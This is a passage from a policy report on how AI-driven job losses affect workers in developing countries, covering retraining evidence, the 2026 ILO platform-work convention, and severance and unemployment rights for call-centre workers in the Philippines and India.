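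| ALX South Africa, a technology training provider | 85% of graduates found employment | Has no comparison group and leaves out people who dropped out |

The ALX figure comes closest to measuring employment. But if 80 per cent of similar people found jobs without the course, its effect would be 5 percentage points, not 85. People who choose and complete a demanding technology course probably have better job prospects than the average jobseeker even without it.

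The ILO argues in its report that most workers will use AI tools rather than build them, and should combine basic digital skills with problem-solving and knowledge of their own field. The World Bank cites American research in which workers who learned transferable skills earned significantly more than those who trained for AI-intensive occupations. This finding favours broad training for displaced workers, but it may not hold in countries where far fewer employers use AI.

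Both organisations also support short certificates that workers can combine into a larger qualification. A clerk could study for these in the evenings and stop when she found a job. But the ILO warns that the certificates need quality control and recognition from employers, and India's experience suggests an official certificate alone doesn't guarantee either.

### Who pays for training in mid-career

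High-income countries spend up to 0.35 per cent of GDP on labour market programmes, according to the World Bank. Upper-middle-income countries spend less than 0.10 per cent, and lower-middle-income countries even less. These figures overstate spending on training, because they also include job services, hiring subsidies and unemployment benefits.

In a country with a GDP of $50 billion, 0.10 per cent of GDP is $50 million a year. If the government spent all of it on courses at the Ugandan price, it could train about 106,000 people. About 9,600 more people would have work if the courses raised employment by 9 percentage points, as in Uganda, and about 2,100 if they raised it by 2 points, as in Türkiye.

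Figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for a group of high-income countries show that employers or learners, rather than governments, pay for most training of people aged 35 to 44. In poorer countries, street vendors have no employer to pay for a course, and many could not afford one themselves.

Employers are also unlikely to help workers they are about to dismiss. They have most reason to teach skills useful in their own firm, and Carranza and McKenzie cite evidence from Colombia that firms train too little because workers may leave for a competitor. The World Bank recommends tax credits and grants that cover part of the cost of training, especially for small firms. These could help a bank retrain a clerk for another post, but would do little for her once she had left. India now addresses this gap more directly by requiring employers to pay into a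 reskilling fund for workers they dismiss.

### Training where there are few vacancies

Evidence from the Dominican Republic supports Houngbo's warning that training unconnected to employers' needs can raise false hopes. Carranza and McKenzie cite research on the programme there suggesting that training can reduce employment if trainees then hold out for higher wages or look for work only in the field they studied.

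Answers to whether a lack of skills is the main problem depend partly on who is asked. In a 2023 survey by the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, 77 per cent of employers in 41 countries reported difficulty finding people with the right skills. But when researchers tracked vacancies in Jordan, only 6 per cent took more than two weeks to fill. In Mexico, unemployed people who had stopped looking for work were 4.6 times as likely to blame a lack of nearby jobs as a lack of skills or experience. Employers who report shortages may mean that they can't find skilled people at the wages they offer.

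Carranza and McKenzie think the biggest obstacle in many places is a shortage of jobs, especially good ones. In the World Bank's *Should developing country governments provide job training programs*, they write that policies to improve the supply of workers are likely to fail unless something also supports demand for them.

Evidence is mixed on whether retraining works better when the economy is growing. *Active Labour Market Programmes in Latin America and the Caribbean*, an analysis of 51 programme evaluations, finds that programmes are more successful during growth. The Turkish and Colombian studies, however, found no significant difference in the effects of training between places with many vacancies and places with few. Neither study could measure how many trainees took jobs that other applicants would otherwise have got. When vacancies are scarce, a course can help a trainee find work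 without reducing total unemployment.

Governments can improve trainees' chances of finding work by identifying vacancies before choosing courses, as BRAC did in Uganda. They may also need to help people move. In Bangladesh, a month of training for garment work had a much larger effect when trainees also received help migrating to the cities where the factories were.

Only one of the ten job-matching measures raised employment significantly, and it also brought people into a growing industry. In India, Robert Jensen arranged for recruiters to visit villages and tell young women about jobs in business process outsourcing, which is call-centre and back-office work done for other firms, often foreign ones. Employment rose by 2.4 percentage points over three years. The industry was then starting to boom and needed staff, but today its jobs are among those that AI can most easily replace.

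## The 2026 ILO convention on platform work

Displaced workers look for income on platforms partly because they can start quickly. A clerk who finishes a retraining course and finds no vacancy can open an account with a ride-hailing app and start earning within days. Other platforms offer online work, some of which consists of labelling the images and text that companies use to train AI, so a former office worker may help improve the kind of software that replaced her. On both kinds of platform, software can cut off a worker's income by closing her account.

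On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Conference adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, No. 193. It is the first ILO treaty on platform work and the first to create explicit rights concerning algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, pay, rate or dismiss workers. Negotiators designed it for platform work, not for job losses caused by AI. The text never mentions AI, but its rules on automated systems cover systems that use AI, according to the ILO's questions and answers on the convention.

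The number of people who might benefit is uncertain. Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026) gives a World Bank range of 154 million to 435 million. The World Bank was estimating how many people work online, so the range doesn't show how many drivers and couriers there are.

### Whom the convention covers

The convention defines a digital labour platform as one that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a client's request. This includes motorcycle taxi apps and data-labelling sites. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, concludes from the negotiating record that the convention excludes simple job boards and classified advertisements. It does not cover the former clerk if she advertises her cooked food on a noticeboard site, but it does cover a rider sent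 by an app that takes the order and sets the delivery fee.

The convention applies to employees and the self-employed, in the formal and the informal economy. This makes it more useful to displaced workers than most older ILO standards, which were written for people with an employer. It also calls for governments to "facilitate formalization", including by registering self-employed workers. Registration could help governments find these workers to enrol them in insurance or pay them benefits.

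A state can exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers where it faces special and substantial problems. It must first consult employers and workers, and then give the ILO its reasons. Where practicable, it must also extend protection to the excluded groups over time.

### How firm the duties are

Nearly every article begins with the words "Each Member shall", but what follows varies a great deal.

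| Subject | Operative words | What the state has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Telling workers about automated systems | "shall require" | Make platforms disclose the systems and their effects |
| Personal data | "shall ensure" | Give workers a right to request access, correction and erasure |
| Social security | "shall take measures to ensure" | Treat platform workers no worse than others with the same employment status |
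| Employment status | "shall take appropriate measures" | Choose a way to classify workers correctly |
| Explanation and review of automated decisions | "shall take appropriate measures to require" | Choose how platforms must provide them |
| Minimum pay for the self-employed | "shall give consideration" | Consider it, and possibly decide against it |

De Stefano argues that "appropriate" measures must still work in practice, so a government could not comply by adopting a rule that had no effect. This is a reasonable but sympathetic reading, since he assisted the Workers' Group in the negotiations and had drafted a model convention for the International Trade Union Confederation. As he notes, the employers' and workers' spokespersons settled several of the most disputed articles in private, including those on automated decisions and deactivation. Courts will therefore have less of a record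 to consult when interpreting them.

### Employment status, pay and social security

Many platforms treat their workers as independent contractors. The convention requires governments to ensure that classification is "guided mainly by the facts" of how people work and are paid. If an app sets a driver's fares, assigns her passengers and can punish her for refusing trips, these facts count in favour of treating her as an employee, whatever her contract says. The convention does not presume that platform workers are employees.

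An earlier draft had "primarily" instead of "mainly", and employers also secured the addition of "among other elements". De Stefano thinks this wording leaves room for national laws that presume employment. But in Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, Sangam Tripathy, an adviser to an Indian federation of app-based transport workers, fears that ride-hailing companies could exploit the added phrase if they charge drivers a subscription, as many do in India. A company that takes a flat fee can present itself as a seller of software rather than an employer. The wording allows both readings, so its effect will depend on national laws and courts.

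The classification matters because only employees are guaranteed the minimum wage. Suppose the clerk spends 200 hours a month on her motorcycle taxi and receives $300 after the platform's commission. Fuel and repairs cost her $120, which leaves $180, or 90 cents an hour. If the minimum wage is $1.20 an hour and all her hours count, an employee would be owed at least $240, plus compensation for expenses in line with national law. If the law required full compensation, she would keep $240 instead of $180. As a self-employed driver, she would have no right to the extra $60. The convention also leaves open whether the time she spends waiting for passengers counts as work.

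Social security also depends on status. If other self-employed people in the clerk's country have no unemployment insurance, the state can treat her equally by giving her none. Tripathy argues that this rewards misclassification, because a platform that calls its drivers self-employed can avoid the contributions an employer would pay. De Stefano accepts that the rule may leave gaps but points out that governments can do more than it requires. In low-income countries, almost no worker has a right to unemployment benefits, so the clerk would not have that right even if she were correctly classified as an employee.

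### When software suspends an account

Workers gain most clearly from the convention's rules on automated decisions. Before a worker starts, the platform must tell them whether it uses automated systems to monitor or evaluate work or to make decisions about it, and how far those systems affect their working conditions and access to work. It must also tell workers' representatives.

Suppose the platform's software then suspends her account because it wrongly flags an unusual route as fraud. She can ask for a written explanation and, "as appropriate", a review of the decision. The platform must respond without unreasonable delay and with "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano argues that a person must be able to examine the facts and reverse the decision, since a second automated check would probably repeat the mistake. Tripathy is less confident, because negotiators replaced a requirement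 for human review with this vaguer wording. They also removed workers' representatives from the article, so the clerk may have to pursue the case alone.

If the software leaves her account open but sends her fewer passengers, she has a weaker claim. She can request an explanation, but the article provides for review only of withheld payments, suspension, deactivation and termination. The text doesn't mention hidden restrictions like this, but De Stefano suggests that the separate ban on unlawful suspension could cover them.

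That ban applies to suspension, deactivation or termination on "discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds". Tripathy reads it as requiring the platform to justify its decision, but the article contains no rule on who bears the burden of proof. De Stefano argues, more modestly, that a country's general law may already forbid arbitrary or bad-faith terminations, and that the convention would then cover them. In a country without such a law, a platform could close the clerk's account for a trivial reason without clearly breaching the article. The convention sets no notice period and doesn't require the platform to pay her while it reviews her case.

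Information about algorithms was one of the most disputed subjects. An article in Bot Populi by a representative of Public Services International, a federation of public-sector unions, describes a 2025 proposal to give workers and their representatives access to source code. The final text doesn't include this right and requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. For most drivers, a plain explanation of why they are getting less work would be more useful than source code. But a union that suspects an algorithm results in lower pay for migrants would need data on many workers, and the convention doesn't clearly entitle the union to that data.

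Even a strong right to information helps workers only if someone can use it. Spain's Riders' Law entitles workers' representatives to know the rules behind the algorithms that manage staff, but Bot Populi reports that neither unions nor labour inspectors in Spain have the expertise to use the law fully. Labour inspectorates in poorer countries usually have fewer staff and less money.

### Data labellers and content moderators in Kenya and India

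Human Rights Watch gives data labelling and content moderation as examples of online work under the convention. Data labellers mark up examples for AI systems to learn from, for instance by outlining pedestrians in photographs or rating a chatbot's answers. Content moderators decide whether posts break a website's rules. In practice, whether the convention covers these workers depends on how a company hires them.

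Many moderators in Nairobi worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm, rather than through a platform account. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* magazine that Sama had paid Kenyans about $1.32 to $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which used the labels to make ChatGPT safer. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, which also had to cover Sama's other costs.

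Sama also moderated Facebook posts until early 2023, when it stopped and dismissed its moderators. More than 180 of them sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. More than 140 were diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to medical reports in the case. People who sue are more likely than their colleagues to have suffered harm, so this is not the rate among all moderators, but it is strong evidence that the work can be dangerous. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, although Meta had argued that it was a foreign company and not their employer.

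The convention's safety rules would suit content moderation. Platform workers may withdraw from a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their health, and De Stefano applies this to harmful online content. But an outsourcing firm with ordinary employees may not be a digital labour platform. The convention covers intermediaries only where they stand between a platform and its workers, and a social media company that buys moderation doesn't obviously count as a labour platform. Equidem's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Must Include Outsourced and Migrant Workers*, a briefing for the negotiators, warned that the treaty could miss people whom platforms hire through outsourcing firms and staffing agencies. The final text partly addresses this concern by requiring states to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries.

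Labellers with accounts on an online platform fit the definition better, but the platform may leave their country. In March 2024, Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped offering work in Kenya. A government can apply the convention to platforms operating on its territory but has little power over one that has left, so a worker with unpaid earnings might have to claim them abroad. Under the convention, her contract should "preferably" follow the law of the country where she works, but the same article also refers to "contractual arrangements". Tripathy fears that platforms will use this phrase to choose a more convenient law. De Stefano replies that the convention separately guarantees easy access to effective remedies, so a contract that requires a labeller to pursue a $60 claim in a distant court should not be upheld.

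Conditions in India vary widely. Reuters reported in 2019 that moderators at the outsourcing firm Genpact in Hyderabad reviewed about 2,000 Facebook posts in an eight-hour shift, or roughly one every 14 seconds. Karya, an Indian non-profit organisation that collects speech and text data for AI companies, was paying about $5 an hour in 2023, far above the local minimum wage. It capped each person's earnings so that it could offer the work to more people. Karya shows that data work can pay well, but a clerk could use it only as a supplement or for a short time between jobs.

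### When AI removes the work itself

Convention 193 regulates platform work and has no provisions specifically for workers displaced by AI. It provides no severance pay, income support or right to retraining. Under its article on skills, governments need only "encourage career and skills development", in line with national circumstances.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 people labelling photographs and buys software that does 80 per cent of the work. It could close 800 accounts, which would entitle each of those workers to an explanation and perhaps a review. The platform could probably satisfy this by saying it no longer needed them, because replacing labellers with software is neither discriminatory nor, in most countries, unlawful. It could also keep all 1,000 accounts open and offer each worker a fifth as many tasks. The workers' total income would fall just as far, but nobody would lose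 an account. The ILO's older convention on dismissal would require notice and consultation in a country that had ratified it, but only if the labellers were employees.

The convention does not protect existing drivers' earnings when displaced office workers join the same app and compete for passengers. If the drivers were employees, a minimum wage would limit how far their earnings could fall, but the platform might respond by restricting how many people could log in.

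The convention's rules on algorithms also apply only to platform work. They don't cover a bank that uses software to rate its clerks and choose whom to dismiss. According to Bot Populi, the workplace safety law in the Australian state of New South Wales now covers risks from digital work systems for all workers, and gives union safety representatives a right to inspect the systems if they suspect a breach.

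### The negotiations and the vote

A meeting of experts in 2022 ended without agreed conclusions, but the ILO's Governing Body put a treaty on the Conference's agenda the next year. Tripathy estimates that delegates agreed on only about 15 per cent of the proposed text in 2025. They had to settle the rest in two weeks in June 2026.

The Conference adopted the convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Each member state has two votes for its government, one for its employers and one for its workers, so these totals count delegates rather than countries. Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India's labour laws* reports that India's employer and worker delegates voted in favour while its government abstained.

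| Position | Governments |
|---|---|
| In favour | China, France, Germany, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Namibia, South Africa and others |
| Against | New Zealand, United States |
| Abstained | Argentina, Bangladesh, Chile, India, Libya, United Kingdom and others |

The American delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, argued that rigid rules would hinder innovation and hurt the workers they were meant to help. India wanted countries to have time to develop rules suited to their own labour markets. India's concern has some merit, because platforms create work in a country short of regular jobs. A strict rule could reduce openings for people like the clerk, although we can't tell from these arguments by how much.

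Employers' representatives tried to limit many duties to what national law and practice already required. Indonesia's employers' association had called in 2025 for an "adaptive, realistic and supportive" instrument, according to a paid article in The Jakarta Post (2025). Unions won broad coverage and the rules on algorithms, but not the minimum pay and social security they wanted for all platform workers, whatever their status. Most employer delegates still voted for the final text.

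Unions disagree about the convention. ITUC-Asia Pacific (2026), the regional trade union body, called it a major breakthrough. GIPSWU, an Indian gig workers' union, objected that the text leaves "too much discretion with governments" (Counterview, 2026). Both judgements could be right, since a treaty can set a precedent without changing much for drivers this year.

The Conference ran out of time to adopt the recommendation meant to accompany the convention with detailed guidance. In May, Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention* (2026) criticised drafters for moving several provisions from the convention to the recommendation. Unless delegates moved them back in June, those provisions now have no force, even as guidance. Tripathy expects the recommendation to return to the Conference in two or three years.

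### Ratification and entry into force

The convention enters into force 12 months after the ILO registers two ratifications, as the law firm Garrigues explains. No completed ratification was publicly known by early December 2026. If the ILO had registered none by then, the convention cannot bind any state before December 2027.

Brazil appears to have gone furthest towards ratifying the convention. *Governo envia ao Congresso proposta de ratificação da Convenção 193 da OIT* (Lemos and Carvalho, 2026) reported on 12 November that the government had sent it to Congress, where it needs 60 per cent of the votes. Uruguay's labour ministry was considering ratification in August (Barrios, 2026, *Ministerio de Trabajo analiza adaptar las normas ante una IA*). In Mauritius, unions met the labour minister on 7 September to press for ratification (BWI, *Mauritius*).

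### Platform laws in Uruguay, Mexico and India

Uruguay and Mexico adopted laws on platform work before the convention existed, but neither law was a response to displacement by AI. Mexico's experience is more relevant to poorer countries because Uruguay is a high-income country.

| | Uruguay, Law 20.396 | Mexico, platform labour reform |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Adopted in February 2025 | In force from June 2025 |
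| Work covered | Deliveries and urban passenger transport | Platform work that requires physical presence |
| Employment status | Depends on the facts of each case | Employee if monthly net earnings reach the minimum wage |
| Protection for other workers | Accident insurance and collective rights for the self-employed | Accident cover during a task |
| Algorithms | Information about automated systems and explanations of decisions | A written policy on how algorithms manage the work |

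Neither law would help a data labeller who works from home.

The Uruguayan law resembles the convention in giving employees and self-employed workers some of the same rights without deciding who belongs in which group. It also limits employees to 48 hours a week on any one platform. It doesn't enrol drivers in employees' insurance automatically, so there is no enrolment figure comparable to Mexico's. Labour inspectors can enforce its rules, but a driver who wants recognition as an employee may still have to go to court. Eighteen months after the law's adoption, Uruguay's deputy labour minister, Hugo Barretto, told Barrios that technologies of this kind tend to widen the gap in bargaining power between worker and employer. He was discussing AI at work in general, not the law, but his comment suggests that the ministry doesn't regard the problem as solved.

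Mexico uses an earnings test to decide whether a platform worker is an employee. In 2025 the threshold was about 8,364 pesos a month, after a standard deduction for expenses. A courier with net earnings of 8,000 pesos in one month and 9,000 in the next would be independent in the first month and an employee in the second. As an employee, she would gain benefits including health cover and pension contributions, but not unemployment insurance, because Mexico has no national scheme.

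Enrolment was fast because platforms already record every payment and the social security institute, IMSS, can collect contributions directly from them. IMSS counted about 1.3 million platform workers in July 2025, the first full month, but only around a tenth earned enough for full coverage. Many of the others probably drove or delivered only occasionally. The earnings threshold also denies full coverage to people who depend on a platform but get little work from it, as a newly displaced clerk might in her first months. Because workers are paid only for the time between accepting a task and completing it, she could be logged in for 50 hours a week and still fall below the threshold.

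India has relied more on welfare funds. The government estimates that the country had about 12 million gig workers in the 2025 financial year. India's Code on Social Security, in force since November 2025, recognises these workers but defines gig work as outside the traditional employment relationship, which could conflict with the convention's rule that employment status should depend on the facts of the work. Bihar, Jharkhand, Karnataka and Telangana go further than the national code by requiring platforms to disclose some information about automated systems. Jharkhand also provides for minimum pay linked to the time and distance of a task.

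Policy Circle warns that new funds could repeat the failures of India's welfare boards for construction workers, which often registered only some eligible workers and in some states left large sums unspent. A platform fund could avoid the registration problem by enrolling workers from the apps' records, as Mexico does. It would still have to decide what to pay a driver whose account closes, and none of these state laws gives her an income while she looks for other work.

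## Call-centre and back-office workers in the Philippines and India

Call-centre agents in Manila or Bengaluru usually have an employer, a payslip and social insurance, unlike most ride-hailing drivers. If they lose their jobs to AI, they can make claims under existing labour law. The World Bank uses dismissed call-centre agents as the example for its single support package, and names India and the Philippines as countries where business process outsourcing has created jobs and growth.

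### How many people do this work

The Philippine industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion, according to its trade association, IBPAP, cited by the economist J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Those workers made up about 4 per cent of all employed Filipinos. Contact centres and related business services account for 1.68 million of the jobs, up 4 per cent in a year, according to a second industry body cited in Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026).

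IT services and outsourcing together employ more than 4 million people in India, including programmers as well as call-centre staff, according to *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026). This figure may be out of date, because the same slides put Philippine outsourcing at 1.3 million workers, far below the industry's own count. India's software services exports amount to 5.2 per cent of GDP and its business services exports to 3.3 per cent, according to Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026).

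These jobs matter more to women and graduates than their share of total employment suggests. Women hold more than half of Philippine outsourcing jobs and roughly a third of jobs in India's technology industry, a much larger share than in most other formal private employment in India. Many Philippine agents have attended college, although employers often don't require a degree. A clerk who loses one of these jobs may find few others nearby with a similar salary and social insurance.

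### Growth in the Philippines, and two forecasts for 2028

IBPAP once aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028. Its new roadmap has a best case of 2.14 million and a slower scenario in which employment falls slightly while revenue still grows (Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026)).

| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
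| 2025 | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | about $21,300 |
| 2028, slower growth | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | about $23,400 |
| 2028, accelerated growth | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | about $23,600 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is nearly the same in both scenarios. IBPAP therefore seems to expect each worker to bring in about 10 per cent more revenue in either case, with the number of jobs depending on how much work foreign clients buy.

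Punongbayan thinks the lower target partly corrects an unrealistic one. Reaching 2.5 million would have required growth of about 9.6 per cent a year, but the industry grew by 3.7 per cent in 2025. He also points out that AI may have displaced workers even if employment is rising, since firms can cut some jobs while adding others, and might have hired more without AI.

Even in the slower scenario, the industry could shrink without mass dismissals. If 30 per cent of its workers, or about 567,000 people, leave each year, firms could cut the workforce by 40,000 over three years by hiring about 13,000 fewer people a year than they lose. The reduced hiring would mostly hurt young applicants.

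The trade associations have an interest in these numbers because they want to reassure clients, recruits and the government. Some of the gloomier coverage also comes from interested parties. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that export revenue is rising while job growth slows, but it appeared in a trade publication for Latin American outsourcing firms, which compete with the Philippines.

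American politics could also reduce hiring. The bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill in Congress and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission would discourage companies from sending call-centre work abroad. Clients might postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect, and any resulting fall in hiring would look much like displacement by AI.

### Mixed signals from India

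Indian figures conflict, partly because they cover different workers. The Indian staffing company Quess found that procurement roles in multinationals' own Indian offices fell by 41.7 per cent in 2025. Customer support, analytics and finance roles also fell steeply, according to Business Standard's *AI reshapes non-tech GCC jobs as routine roles see sharp declines* (2026). Quess earns money from recruitment, so it sees changes in hiring early, but not necessarily changes in staff numbers.

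Nomura, a Japanese bank, is more optimistic, estimating that India has added 2.6 AI jobs for every role lost (Business Today, *India adds 2.6 AI jobs for every role lost*, 2026). However, companies are moving away from hiring in bulk and training recruits afterwards, and now prefer people who already have AI skills, so a dismissed call-centre agent might not qualify for any of the new jobs. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) also reports that India's biggest IT firms are hiring far fewer new graduates.

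Nasscom, India's technology industry association, said in June 2026 that AI would strengthen the sector and create demand for work such as cybersecurity and modernising old software (IANS, *AI to expand, not reduce role of India's IT services sector*, 2026). By late November it was warning that AI could shrink the markets for call centres and software maintenance, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026). Both could be right if software firms win new contracts while call centres lose theirs. The November warning deserves some weight because a trade association has little reason to exaggerate its members' losses.

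### The reported 39 per cent fall in outsourced jobs

The most striking evidence of job losses comes from online freelancing. The World Bank states that jobs outsourced to developing countries through one major platform fell by 39 per cent in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Its chapter on jobs cites the study by Betai and Chen as evidence of such losses.

Betai and Chen analysed contracts on a large platform from January 2022 to December 2024. They had a GPT model score more than 2,700 skills by how well AI could perform them, then compared high- and low-scoring skills before and after ChatGPT's release. For a skill with an average score, contracts with workers in developing countries fell by 34 per cent. Betai and Chen found no effect on workers in developed countries.

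The slides give two figures for the fall in the contracts' total value, 43 and 53 per cent. The larger one appears to be a logarithm that they did not convert into a percentage. At average exposure, their estimate implies a change of −0.53 in the logarithm of value, which is a fall of

1 − e^(−0.53) ≈ 41%

The logarithm of the number of contracts fell by about 0.395, which is a fall of about 33 per cent in the number itself. The World Bank may have got its figure of 39 per cent by reading the change in the logarithm directly as a percentage, which would give 39 or 40. But it dates the fall to 2025, after Betai and Chen's data end, so it may have used a later version of the study or another source.

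Whichever figure is right, the study measures the fall relative to skills that AI could not perform, so total outsourcing on the platform may have fallen by more or less. The exposure scores are also imperfect. The model rated COBOL, an old programming language, among the skills AI was least able to perform, although AI can write and translate it.

The losses were very uneven. People who stayed on the platform had 37 per cent fewer jobs, but each was worth 41 per cent more on average, and their total earnings did not change significantly. The number of active workers fell by 35 per cent, and the top 1 per cent of workers took a much larger share of the remaining jobs and earnings.

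The experience of Ethel de Borja, a Filipino freelance writer, fits this pattern. She wrote two 30,000-word books a month for an online company at 35,000 pesos each, but by May 2025 she had no book projects left, according to Newswav's *What AI cost one Filipino freelance writer*. A client can drop a freelancer by simply not ordering more work, but a bank with a three-year call-centre contract can't leave so quickly. The platform results therefore probably overstate what has happened to employees so far, though they may be an early sign of what could happen when such contracts come up for renewal.

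### Studies that find no loss

The World Bank also cites research in which Stapleton and O'Kane found that AI increases the offshoring of services, and a 2026 study in which Bastos and Nayyar found no measurable effect. Stapleton and O'Kane's research dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about software that can hold a conversation with a customer.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) estimates the effect of AI coding tools by comparing hiring before and after a "contract review" in 4,509 firms with staff in India. A year after the review, technical hiring in India had fallen by an estimated 6 per cent (−0.060 log points, standard error 0.189). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 36 per cent, so the result is too imprecise to show a loss or to rule out a large one. The study covers programmers,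 and AI may affect call-centre agents differently.

An ILO review from June 2026, which Punongbayan cites, concluded that AI had changed how people work but that large-scale displacement remained limited. But job postings at multinationals' South Asian affiliates have weakened. The evidence so far best fits reduced hiring for routine work in an industry that is still growing, at least in the Philippines.

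### How AI could increase or reduce outsourcing

AI can help an agent answer more calls, which lowers the price of the service. In a well-known study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI assistant helped customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, to resolve 15 per cent more issues per hour. If employers pass the whole saving on to clients, the number of agents they need is

L = L₀ × g^(ε − 1)

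where L₀ is the original number, g is output per agent compared with before (here 1.15), and ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly clients respond to a lower price. A call centre with 100 agents would need 93 if ε were 0.5, because clients would buy only slightly more. It would still need 100 if ε were 1, and 115 if ε were 2.

The agents in that study used an assistant from before ChatGPT, and today's software is far more capable. If AI doubled each agent's output and ε were 0.5, the call centre would need only 71 people. The formula also applies only if a person handles every call. When software handles calls alone, a lower price may bring in more calls without creating work for agents.

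AI also changes where clients want the work done. The assistant helped less experienced agents most. If similar tools make up for gaps in product knowledge or language, American companies might send abroad complex calls they used to handle at home. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* makes the same argument about Indian engineers, whose lower wages could become more attractive if AI made it easier to work with them remotely.

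Full automation has the opposite effect. Suppose an hour of calls costs a client $25 with American agents, $12 with Filipino agents and $6 with software. The Filipino agents' lower wages no longer give them an advantage, because the software costs even less. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* similarly argues that AI could reverse the movement of routine service jobs to poorer countries, depending on how the technology develops. A single client could also automate password resets while moving complicated insurance claims from Ohio to Manila. The industry's revenue could then rise even as it offered fewer jobs to beginners.

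### International advice and the measures that match it

The ILO's 2016 study *ASEAN in Transformation* put 89 per cent of outsourcing workers in the Philippines at high risk of automation. The industry has added several hundred thousand jobs since, which is a reason for caution about newer forecasts that are also based on what technology could do. But the software of 2016 could not hold a natural conversation, so the earlier false alarm is weak evidence that call-centre agents are safe now.

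The IMF estimates that 14 per cent of Philippine jobs are at risk of displacement, according to Newswav. That would be nearly 7 million jobs, more than three times the number in the outsourcing industry, so a policy for call centres alone would miss most of the people at risk. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva told a summit in India in February 2026 that countries should teach people to "learn to learn" and provide social protection as the labour market changes (Rediff, *AI can help India achieve Viksit Bharat goal*, 2026). This general advice includes no benefit or measure specifically for outsourcing workers.

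The Asian Development Bank (ADB), which lends to governments in the region, studied the Philippine outsourcing and electronics industries in *Reaping the Benefits of Industry 4.0 through Skills Development in the Philippines* (2021). It recommended a plan for each industry, short-course certificates that workers can combine, incentives for firms to train staff, and stronger social protection. The study predates ChatGPT and covers automation in general.

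The table sets the main recommendations beside existing measures in each country. Neither government created these measures for workers displaced by AI.

| Recommendation | Philippines | India |
|---|---|---|
| Consult workers about new technology (ILO) | Notice of dismissal to the worker and the labour department | Works committees with equal numbers from each side |
| Combine income support, training and placement (World Bank) | Separate insurance, training and job-matching agencies | A cash payment through the reskilling fund |
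| Strengthen social protection (IMF) | Unemployment benefit since 2019 | New labour codes since November 2025 |
| Reward firms that train (ADB, for the Philippines) | Tax deductions under a 2024 law on workplace training | Not part of the ADB study |

Existing measures match the proposals only loosely. The ILO, for instance, wants early consultation, not just notice of dismissal. The World Bank's package would also need a shared claims system that enrolled agents in training and job matching when they applied for benefits.

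### What a dismissed agent can claim in Manila

The Philippine Labor Code lists the "installation of labor-saving devices" among the lawful reasons for dismissal, in wording that dates from the 1970s. An employer who dismisses a worker for this reason must give the worker and the labour department a month's notice, and pay the worker at least one month's wage for each year of service.

A worker in the Philippines who loses her job may also claim the involuntary separation benefit, an unemployment payment introduced by the Social Security Act of 2018. It pays half of her average monthly salary credit, the part of her wage used to calculate benefits, for up to two months. Dismissal because of redundancy or labour-saving devices counts as involuntary. Under the contribution schedule that began in 2025, the credit for this benefit is capped at 20,000 pesos, so the maximum is 10,000 pesos a month,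 or 20,000 in total.

Suppose an agent earns 25,000 pesos a month and has worked for four years when her employer replaces her with AI. She should receive 100,000 pesos from the employer and 20,000 from social security, a total of 4.8 months' wages. The social security benefit is worth 0.8 months' wages, compared with about 1.35 months' wages, paid over 13 weeks, under the ordinary minimum in the ILO's Convention No. 102.

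Her separation pay depends on the reason for her dismissal. If a foreign client automates the work and ends its contract, the call centre may dismiss her to prevent losses. The law then requires only half a month's wage per year of service, which would halve her separation pay to 50,000 pesos. The employer can also suspend her without pay for up to six months while it looks for another client, a practice that Filipino workers call "floating status". She could not claim the insurance during that time because she would still be an employee.

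The benefit excludes many of the workers AI is most likely to affect. A member needs at least 36 monthly contributions, including 12 in the 18 months before losing her job, and can claim only once every three years. An agent dismissed after two years in her first job would get nothing. Freelancers such as de Borja are also excluded because the benefit does not cover the self-employed.

### What a dismissed agent can claim in Bengaluru

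Under India's Industrial Relations Code, an employer who dismisses a worker for reasons such as redundancy ("retrenchment" in Indian law) must give her a month's notice or pay instead, and must also pay her 15 days' wages for each completed year of service.

The reskilling fund is new. Parliament provided for it in 2020, and the central government set it up on 8 May 2026, according to Taxmann's *Govt. Establishes Worker Re-skilling Fund Under IR Code* (2026). For each retrenched worker, the employer must pay 15 days' wages into the fund, on top of the worker's ordinary compensation, according to DLA Piper's *New Labour Codes usher in a new era of compliance (update)*. The government can change the number of days and may add money from other sources.

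The employer has ten days after the dismissal to pay the fund. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Industrial Relations (Central) Rules, 2026*, the fund must pay the worker within 45 days of receiving the money, but another PRS summary counts the 45 days from the dismissal. The maximum wait is therefore either 45 or 55 days. A worker retrenched on the day the fund began should have received her money by 22 June or 2 July 2026.

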